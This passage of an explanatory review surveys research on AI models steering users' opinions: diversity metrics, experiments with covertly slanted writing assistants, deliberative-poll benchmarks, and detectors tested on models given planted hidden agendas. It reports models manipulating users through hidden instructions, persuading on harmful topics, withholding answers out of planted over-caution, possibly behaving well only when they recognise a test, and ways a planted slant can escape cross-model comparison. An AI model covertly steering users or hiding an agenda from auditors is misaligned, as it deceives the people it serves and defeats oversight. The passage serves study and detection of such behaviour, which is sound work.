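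Because embeddings respond so strongly to subject matter, they would probably also place essays for and against rent control close together. Counting distinct arguments avoids this problem. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, used an LLM judge to extract each essay's main argument and decide which arguments substantially overlapped. Their unique rate is the expected share of arguments with no match in a sample of *m* essays. If a group has *n* arguments and argument *i* overlaps with *d*<sub>i</sub> others, then

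*U*<sub>m</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ C(*n* − 1 − *d*<sub>i</sub>, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose two of five essays make the same argument and the other three each make a different one. Across all five, the unique rate is 3/5, or 60%. In a random sample of three, each of the two matching essays has a 50% chance of appearing without the other, so the rate rises to (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 80%. Groups therefore have to be compared at the same sample size.

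Kim and colleagues applied this to 195 *New York Times* debates containing 1,039 human essays and had five models answer the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up on total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. The newspaper had invited its contributors, presumably in part because they would disagree, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary writers.

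The same study shows that essays can be balanced between sides without being varied in their arguments. On questions with two clear sides, 56.1% of the models' essays supported the proposition, compared with 49.7% of the human essays. When the researchers asked for diverse essays, the models' share fell to 49.6%, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. An audit that checked only the balance between sides would have missed this lack of variety.

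Unique rates ignore how often each argument or claim occurs. Entropy takes that into account, and its exponential gives an effective number of answers:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answer *i*. Four equally common answers give *D* = 4. Two answers with shares of 95% and 5% give about 1.2, because one of them hardly matters.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) calculated this number for factual claims. The researchers broke 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Variety generally increased over about three years of model releases, but every model's claims were still less varied than those in the top results of a web search. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones.

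*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reduced the task to a single choice, which needs neither embeddings nor a judge. It gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted the one-word answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. An earlier version of the census covered 44 models and 31 prompts.

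Parikh also compared models with people, using surveys in which people listed members of a category. When listing trees, 31% of them put oak first. In 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, counting one vote per model, and 8.9 for people. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader population would probably vary more. When asked for a country, models gave more varied answers than people did, because 66% of the Americans named their own.

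### How alike their users become

Evidence about users comes mostly from their writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and found that when language models rewrote text, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. The models preserved the core content, so people's writing styles can become more alike without their opinions doing so.

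In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) also found changes in the positions people took. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 access to a chatbot. Among those who used it heavily, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. That resembles the four tenants moving to 5.

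However, the researchers randomised access to the chatbot, not how much people used it. About half of the 55 wrote most of the text themselves, and their essays resembled those of the control group. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the chatbot write, in which case the chatbot did not cause all of the extra neutrality. The neutral essays also don't show that the writers' beliefs changed.

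A second experiment avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in a common direction, towards supporting self-driving cars.

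A model could change the meaning of a text even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a language model. The reviews attributed to a model gave scores a full point higher on average. A measure of spread could miss a uniform rise of that kind, because the scores would stay the same distance apart.

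### Edits that lean the same way

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) explicitly measures the direction in which AI edits shift the opinion in a text. The researchers, based in Oxford and Potsdam, gave nine models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn the arguments into posts and to improve the existing posts, keeping the original meaning in both cases. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's.

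Models from different companies generally moved the posts they edited in similar directions, such as towards gun control and feminism and against atheism. Their edits correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions they expressed when asked directly. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism but made other people's posts less favourable to it. An audit that only asked models for their opinions would get the direction of their influence on that topic wrong.

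To study what such edits do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe them with a straight line:

*y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

Here *x* is the original opinion, *y* is the edited one, ν is the position towards which the model pulls, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original difference from ν that remains after editing. For the tenants who move halfway to 7, *m* is 0.5 and ν is 7. A smaller *m* means less variety. Describing a uniform rise of one point requires the more general line *y* = *mx* + *b*, with *m* = 1 and *b* = 1. An auditor who fits that line to pairs of original and edited posts can therefore detect both a loss of variety and a one-directional shift.

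This method also works on at least one simple form of deliberate steering. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the system prompt, and the models' edits shifted as expected. Their bias in favour of abortion weakened as the added viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed. The researchers did not test an instruction that told the model to hide its agenda.

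Small biases could grow as people respond to one another's edited posts. In a simplified network where everyone gives weight λ to their initial opinion and the rest to what they read, the eventual shift in average opinion is the average bias of a single round of edits multiplied by

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)]

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, the factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. In simulations on real social networks, the factor reached 8.9. Both figures depend on assumptions about how people influence each other, and nobody has measured such a shift on a real platform.

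The researchers also traced one bias to a specific instruction. They recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok, and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok supported the pro-life posts considerably more often. The researchers then removed X's four published guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that called for "challenging mainstream narratives", they no longer found a statistically significant bias. The experiment shows which instruction was responsible, but not whether anyone at X wanted Grok to favour the pro-life side. The researchers could run it only because X publishes its instructions, which an operator with a secret agenda would not do.

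### Finding the model that disagrees

Even without access to the instructions, an investigator can look for a model that departs from the others on one subject, as Qwen did on Chinese politics in *IssueBench*. Parikh's census includes a score for such departures, called surprisal:

*s* = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*

where *p* is the answer's share among all other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a thirty-second scores 5 bits. Parikh adds one to each answer's count so that an answer no other model gave still gets a finite score.

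Suppose an auditor asks 105 models, eight times each, to name a reliable home insurer, and scores one model against the other 104. Those 104 models give 832 answers, of which 790 name the same large company. The model being scored gets about 0.1 bits if it also names that company, and about 9.7 bits if it always names a small company no other model mentions, assuming ten different companies come up in all.

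The auditor has to look at that question separately, because the departure adds only 0.1 bits to the chatbot's average over 96 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average of the 105 models in the census, at 1.00 bits, and the next model scored 1.12. With this one change, Opus 4.5 would still have ranked as the most conventional.

The method needs a strong consensus to compare against. One answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of Parikh's 96 categories, but honesty, the most common virtue, made up only 23%. Models that don't give the most common answer usually give the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. A chatbot that recommends the second most popular insurer is therefore much weaker evidence of an agenda than one that recommends a company no other model names.

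Most departures from other models' answers will be innocent. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in eight runs out of eight, and there is no reason to suspect manipulation. Ordinary retraining can also move a model away from the rest. DeepSeek's average surprisal doubled from 1.61 to 3.23 bits between two versions built on the same base model. Twenty-five models that can reason before answering gave less conventional answers with reasoning switched off. On political questions, models may differ because their developers chose different policies or because one has more recent information.

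A slant that all models share produces no outlier. If an auditor compared the models in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study only with one another, their shared tilt towards gun control would look normal. To detect it, the auditor needs an outside reference, such as the original posts.

A principal can exploit this by pushing a model further in a direction it already leans. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained a small Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including a few planted metaphors. A single example using the model's favourite image for a subject made that image appear in 48% to 92% of its answers on the subject. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no lasting effect, and the model adopted that comparison only when the training data included five to seven copies. If political positions behave like metaphors, which the study did not test, the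 easiest agenda to plant is also the one that a comparison with other models is least likely to expose.

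## Experiments with ordinary and slanted assistants

Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether a slanted assistant changes anyone's mind. In the best-known experiments, they slanted the assistant on purpose, so the results are relevant to both deliberate and unintended steering.

### Measuring a change of mind

In the usual design, researchers ask people for their opinion, randomly assign them to use an assistant or to a control group, and ask again. The effect of the assistant is the average change among its users minus the average change in the control group:

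effect = (*A*<sub>after</sub> − *A*<sub>before</sub>) − (*C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>)

Suppose tenants who discuss rent control with a chatbot move from 5.0 to 5.6 on a ten-point scale, while the control group moves from 5.0 to 5.2. The effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.4 points, because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Thinking about a question can firm up a vague view, and people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second.

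Random assignment lets researchers attribute an effect to whatever the assistant's users received and the control group did not. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a British study of spoken conversations about feminism, the control group recorded a short clip of their own views, so both groups thought about feminism but only one talked to a model about it. If the control group had done nothing, the researchers could not have separated the model's influence from the effect of thinking about the subject.

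Measuring opinions at the start is optional, since randomly assigned groups start out alike on average, but it makes the estimate more precise. If people's first and second answers correlate at ρ, adjusting for the first removes a share ρ² of the variation in the second. At ρ = 0.8 that share is 64%, so the researchers need only a little over a third as many participants for the same precision. But people who have just stated a position may feel bound to stick to it.

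Even in a well-run experiment, an average change of zero can mean that two groups moved in opposite directions. A survey taken minutes after a conversation can't show whether a change lasts. Because the experiment compares whole assistants, it also can't show whether people responded to an assistant's facts, tone or convenience, or why the assistant leaned the way it did.

### Writing assistants with a hidden slant

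In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others used an editor in which OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For one group of these writers, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, and for the other group, why it is bad. The model tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

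Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of writers with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here *d* was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If opinions follow a bell curve, 0.22 means that a random user of the favourable assistant would be more positive than a random unaided writer 56% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if the assistant had no effect. The effect on the posts was much larger, at about 0.5, so judging people's beliefs by their posts would have overestimated how far the assistant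 steered them.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, to avoid committing them to a position. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand. The assistant had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so a remembered opinion is a poor substitute for one recorded in advance.

The current evidence comes from two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions that favoured testing moved users almost half a point towards that position on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote unaided, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*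 (Dolan, 2026).

Another group read the model's arguments as a fixed list before writing without the assistant. The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so the influence came partly from writing with the assistant. In an audit, a judge that looked only at the arguments could score the list and the autocomplete the same.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing among ideas the assistant had suggested. The study could not establish cause and effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their attitudes to fit what they had written, inferred their attitudes from it, or found the assistant's arguments easier to recall.

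About 30% of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted as well. Seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes, but these users chose not to accept any, so they may differ from the control group in other ways.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, recorded opinions weeks in advance, which avoided both the commitment problem and the unreliable memories. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, which was liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The control group's attitudes did not move.

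### What users notice, and whether warnings help

Most people can't tell when an assistant is steering them, so user complaints are not a reliable way to detect it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received the biased suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

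In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of users noticed an imbalance when the assistant's suggestions supported their own view, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it. Complaints would therefore partly reflect disagreement, coming mainly from people the assistant argued against rather than from those whose existing views it was hardening. The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant, so we don't know how many people would have called a neutral assistant unbalanced.

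In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before the task and debriefed others straight afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected that telling people about the bias would protect them.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that researchers told to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across 3,208 Americans, the notice cut the change in attitudes by 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

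The two results may be compatible, because people can answer back in a conversation, whereas autocomplete puts the argument into a sentence they are already writing. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since an experiment of modest size can miss a partial reduction. Orchinik and Rand's second study had 1,216 participants, slightly more than the experiment in which warnings failed, and the effect of its general warning narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

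A warning about bias can also make people less receptive to accurate arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT truthfully presented the consensus among economists on subjects such as trade deficits and rent control to 2,144 people who disagreed with it. The model had the same instructions for everyone, but it changed participants' minds 28% less when they had first read that it was biased against their party. These participants also wrote more and argued more. A drop in persuasion after a warning is therefore not evidence that the assistant was manipulating people.

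### Conversations with models left to themselves

The writing experiments don't show how much an ordinary assistant steers people. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant and expected most deployed models to be less one-sided. Other researchers have tested models without assigning them a side.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered voters discuss the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. The experiment took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when Biden was still the presumptive Democratic candidate. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade, but all three favoured Biden. When the voters divided 100 points between the candidates, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 before the conversation to 52.4 after it.

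Biden's lead among the study's participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than the average leaning did because each participant counted as one vote for the candidate they leaned towards, so a neutral voter who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote for Biden.

Another 240 voters wrote down their thoughts on the candidates instead of talking to a model. Compared with them, conversation raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Potter and colleagues describe this group as additional data and show that it resembled the others, so the comparison may not be fully randomized. They also could not say which feature of the conversations moved people. Slant alone does not explain the pattern, because Llama 3 was the most favourable to Biden and had the smallest estimated effect, while GPT-4 was the least favourable and had the largest. The differences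 between the models' effects were within the margin of error, but an auditor could not have reliably judged the models' influence by ranking them by slant.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues tested both built-in and deliberately prompted slant in accounts of two historical events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that accurate answers had modest effects on opinions even when nobody had prompted the chatbot to persuade.

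The most direct comparison of ordinary and slanted assistants found no effect from the ordinary ones. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the positions of 43 models and picked the most liberal and most conservative on each of four topics. Their 1,523 American participants talked to a model for three minutes about a policy proposal, then said whether they supported it. Some models had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Others from the same set were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

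Models that were not assigned a side moved people towards the models' own positions by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The hidden instruction raised this effect by 10.6 points.

That null result does not rule out a small influence. Aldahoul and colleagues compared people who had talked to conservative-leaning models with those who had talked to liberal-leaning ones, and the upper limit of their estimate was an odds ratio of 1.17. If the two kinds of model had equal and opposite effects, each would account for an odds ratio of √1.17, or about 1.08. Odds of 1.08 to 1 correspond to 52%, so an ordinary model could have moved an evenly divided group by about two percentage points. Potter and colleagues found a shift of roughly that size, though on a different scale. The yes-or-no question also could not register changes of opinion too small to make someone switch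 sides.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Aldahoul and colleagues looked for movement towards the model's own position. A conversation can also change people's minds in another direction, for example when they learn something new. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked whether chatbots change opinions in the same way as careful discussion.

They took their standard from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then the organisers survey them again. The change in their answers indicates what the public might think if it had the time and information to consider the question.

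Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, that covered 65 proposals. Some proposals concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and about half concerned how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 people and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel so that chatbot use alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

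On a scale from 0 to 10, the average participant's opinion changed by 0.94 points on the political proposals and by 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages count changes in either direction equally and include ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Far fewer people admitted to any influence in the writing experiments, perhaps because the participants in these conversations had set out to explore their opinions.

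For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the chatbot conversations with the average shift in the deliberative poll. The two were positively correlated for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01). There was no evidence of a correlation among people who had talked about travel (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). These *p*-values indicate how surprising the results would be if there were no relationship, not how strong the relationship is.

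The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

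They found no clear differences between the six models. One of 12 tests, on emissions targets, gave *p* = 0.01, but even if the models were identical, 12 independent tests would have an 11% chance of producing at least one result that extreme. This is limited evidence that the models are alike, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, so a chatbot's popularity may be a poor guide to its influence.

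### Why the design transfers, and what it can't tell

Jakesch and colleagues coined the term "latent persuasion" for influence by a model that may be opinionated by accident. Yet they gave their own assistant its opinion through hidden instructions, as the landlords' association would. Their experiment, which people cite for unintended influence, therefore tested deliberate influence and detected it. Aldahoul and colleagues' results suggest that an instructed slant is easier to detect than an unintended one, because it shifts people's opinions much more.

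For the same reason, one can't tell from the result whether the slant was intended. If GPT-3 had made the same suggestions because of its training data, the expected effect on participants would have been the same.

An experimenter with access to a company's system prompt can learn more by randomising the prompt itself, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues removed X's guidelines one at a time. If people turn against rent control only when the chatbot has the landlords' instruction, the instruction caused the change. Its wording may also make the writer's purpose obvious.

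Without that access, a standard experiment can remove the steering it is meant to detect. DeliberationBench ran each model with the researchers' own minimal system prompt, which is a sensible way to study the model's defaults but would have left out an operator's secret instruction. Participants also started from a suggested opening message that said they were taking part in a survey, and many probably sent it unchanged. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could easily have recognised this one. If the steering reached only a few users, the average across all participants would also hide most of it.

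### Could a deliberative benchmark reveal manipulation?

Unlike the other experiments, a comparison with deliberative polls provides a standard for judging whether a change of mind was a good one. Klenk's test for manipulation needs an ideal answer, which people will disagree about. A deliberative poll instead gives the opinions people reached after hearing reasons from several sides, so the benchmark's designers don't have to pick the right side themselves.

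But the test measures only how people's opinions changed, not what changed them. Suppose deliberation raises support for solar power. A solar company's chatbot that frightened people with invented blackouts would also raise support, and would pass the test. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may produce similar changes through very different mechanisms. They also point out that a chatbot could look suspicious because it gave people better information than the poll did and so moved them the other way.

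The correlation is also a blunt instrument for finding a narrow agenda. It can be written as

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *z*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub>

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the poll's shift on proposal *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the chatbot's, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. Because the formula subtracts the averages, a chatbot that raised support for every proposal by an extra point would get the same score. Now suppose both shifts on one proposal are one standard deviation above average, and a principal reverses the chatbot's. That term changes from +1 to −1, so across 65 proposals the correlation falls by about 2/65, or 0.03. Nobody would notice.

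Examining each proposal separately is more promising. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large divergence individually, especially those that benefit the company that made the model. For instance, a reversed effect on a proposal to regulate chatbots would give investigators a reason to examine the model and the company's files. It would not prove deliberate manipulation, because outdated poll results or new information could produce the same divergence.

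The benchmark can only cover questions with a recent deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years, and they expect many of their other questions to need new polls soon. All the data are American, and they note that people in other political traditions may not accept this kind of deliberation as the standard for legitimate influence. Even a careful organiser has to decide which experts and facts to include. To check the landlords' chatbot this way, a city would first need its own deliberative poll on rent control. The four polls that Hewitt and colleagues used had between 393 and 962 participants each.

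## Detectors tested on models with a planted agenda

To measure how well a detector recognises manipulation, researchers need answers correctly labelled as manipulative or not. In ordinary use, nobody has those labels. If a detector flags a lopsided answer on rent control, the text alone doesn't show whether the flag is right.

To get reliable labels, researchers give a model a planted agenda, a hidden goal that they choose. They then know which answers are manipulative and can count a detector's mistakes. The false negative rate is the share of manipulative answers that the detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of clean answers that it flags. A planted agenda is often cruder than one a real manipulator would use, so a detector's failure on planted agendas is more informative than its success.

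### Benchmarks for manipulative text

Some well-known tests measure a model's propensity instead, meaning how often it produces manipulative cues that the researchers have listed in advance. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts to provoke dark patterns, a term from web design for tricks that lead users to act against their own intentions. Three language models judged the answers in six categories:

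- brand bias: favouring the developer's own products
- user retention: posing as the user's friend
- sycophancy: shading the truth to reinforce the user's beliefs
- anthropomorphization: claiming to be a person or to have feelings
- harmful generation: producing misinformation or criminal advice
- sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it

Across 14 models, dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations on average, ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. Several categories don't require intent to influence the user. For example, Abdulhai and colleagues found that models can change a text's meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. Google's Gemini, one of the three judges, rated brand bias in its own model family more leniently than the other two did.

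*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Nearly 40 newer models averaged 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. These rates are lower than in the original test, but the prompts and categories differ, so they don't show that models improved. One new category, asymmetry abuse, comes close to manipulation on behalf of a principal. It covers cases where a user admits to knowing little and the model takes advantage by recommending whatever benefits the developer or a third party. The rate for this category was 17.8%.

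Both benchmarks use prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so their results don't show how common that behaviour is in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues also could not systematically test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots, where the landlords' instruction would be.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which the research organisation FAR.AI released in August 2025, tests whether a model will try to talk a user into a claim when instructed to. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) gave models this instruction and a simulated user. An evaluator model then judged whether each message tried to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeded. The 600 topics ranged from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and terrorist recruitment.

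GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. The evaluator agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of sampled messages. It was much worse at judging how strong a persuasion attempt was, doing little better than chance on a 100-point scale.

Newer models differ widely in how often they attempt harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied almost every time. Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers raised its reasoning setting. The companies have since released newer models.

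A model can try to persuade without manipulating. Every model in the 2025 study argued for the harmless claims, and the evaluator counted those attempts too. Most also complied on controversial subjects, so the landlords could probably find a model willing to argue against rent control. The researchers note that following an explicit order to persuade differs from persuading covertly or as part of a long-term plan.

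### Ten planted intentions

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, built a test with known labels. They published it in January 2026 and have since revised it. They use the term "hidden intentions" for covert agendas in a model's answers that can manipulate what users believe or do, and they planted ten kinds:

| Category | What the researchers made the model do |
|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Evade questions about AI |
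| Authority bias | Invent credentials when answering legal questions |
| Over-caution ("safetyism") | Withhold answers about pizza |
| Simulated consensus | Invent agreement about intermittent fasting |
| Unsafe coding | Put security flaws into Python code |
| Commercial manipulation | Promote Mercedes in answers about cars |
| Political manipulation | Promote far-right views on immigration |
| Selective personalisation | Reinforce the user's own views on electric cars |
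| Emotional manipulation | Make vulnerable users feel guilty about food |
| Disinformation | Spread falsehoods about China |

Each category also had a second version on another topic. For example, the over-cautious model withheld answers about plants instead of pizza, and the commercial one promoted Lenovo laptops.

The researchers used 400 prompts per category, or 4,000 in total, split evenly between the two versions. About half triggered the planted behaviour and half got a normal answer. The researchers set up software that routed each prompt to a normal or a manipulative role, using one of two small off-the-shelf models without retraining, so a company with few resources could do the same.

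Three people checked a tenth of the answers without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. They agreed with one another least about unsafe code and vagueness.

Srivastav and colleagues first tested simple classifiers, training a separate one for each category on embeddings of the questions and answers. The classifiers did very well on the topic they were trained on but often failed on the other one. For instance, a classifier trained on examples of the model withholding answers about pizza was tested on the same behaviour with questions about plants. In several categories the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of cases caught on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.15.

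The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that resembled manipulative ones. A neutral answer about far-right parties' views on immigration contains much of the same vocabulary as propaganda. A classifier trained on the landlords' rent-control campaign might therefore flag honest summaries of the landlords' position and miss the same tactics in a campaign about zoning.

### How much the judge needs to know

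LLM judges take more account of context. Srivastav and colleagues gave them a description of the one tactic to look for, descriptions of all ten tactics, or only a general request to look for hidden manipulation.

| Judge | What it was told | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The tactic | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten tactics | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | No tactics | 19% | 20% |
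| GPT-5.4 | The tactic | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten tactics | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | No tactics | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | The tactic | 10% | 22% |
| o3 | All ten tactics | 13% | 33% |
| o3 | No tactics | 3% | 52% |

An auditor who doesn't know what kind of manipulation to expect is in the same position as the judge that wasn't told which tactics to look for. Without a description of the tactics, GPT-4.1 flagged more clean answers and missed more manipulative ones, while o3 flagged few clean answers but missed more than half of the manipulative ones. Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% of clean answers.

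Giving the judges all ten descriptions, rather than none, reduced or left unchanged the share of manipulation that GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5.4 missed. But all three also flagged more clean answers, as expected from a longer checklist. Some of those flags may be correct, because a supposedly clean answer can contain a tactic other than the one the researchers were testing.

As a judge, the newer GPT-5.4 missed more manipulation than GPT-4.1 at every level of information. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and these figures don't show how well those models would do. Thinking longer may not help, perhaps because models can reason their way to the wrong answer. One open model, QwQ-32B, often used its reasoning to explain away manipulative answers as harmless.

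The averages don't show how widely detection varied between tactics. Without a description, GPT-4.1 missed 96% of the planted vagueness, and GPT-5.4 and o3 missed practically all of it. GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2% of the politically manipulative answers, but those answers promoted extremist views, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch an imbalance as subtle as the one in the rent-control answer.

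The judges missed more commercial manipulation when they were given a description of it. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of the planted promotion with a description but only 13.5% without one, and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Perhaps the description made the judges flag only clear signs of a sales motive, which a single answer recommending a Mercedes may not contain. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot favours one insurer would do better to compare its treatment of several insurers, as in a paired-prompt audit, than to ask a judge about individual answers.

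### What the labels mean

Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness, over-caution, political slant and the habit of agreeing with the user often arise without anyone intending them. Their test counts an answer as containing a "hidden intention" based on whether their software ordered the behaviour, not on the answer's wording.

The study compares planted behaviour only with normal answers, not with an unintended version of the same behaviour. It therefore shows how well judges recognise certain tactics, but not whether they can tell deliberate manipulation from unintended steering.

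The study's examples from publicly available models, in which nobody had planted an agenda, show this difficulty. In one, a user who had been asked to suggest a cheap, sturdy car wanted to know whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng. A small DeepSeek model referred to "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which the study presents as commercial manipulation. But the model may have garbled the request for a cheap car, and without a planted agenda there is no way to check.

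### Why most flags would be false

About half of the answers in this test are manipulative. In real use the prevalence, meaning the share of answers that contain manipulation, is probably much lower, and a flag then means much less. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are manipulative:

precision = *t*π / [*t*π + *f*(1 − π)]

Here *t* is the share of manipulative answers the detector catches, *f* is its false positive rate and π is the prevalence of manipulative answers. The numerator is the share of all answers that are both manipulative and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all answers that are flagged.

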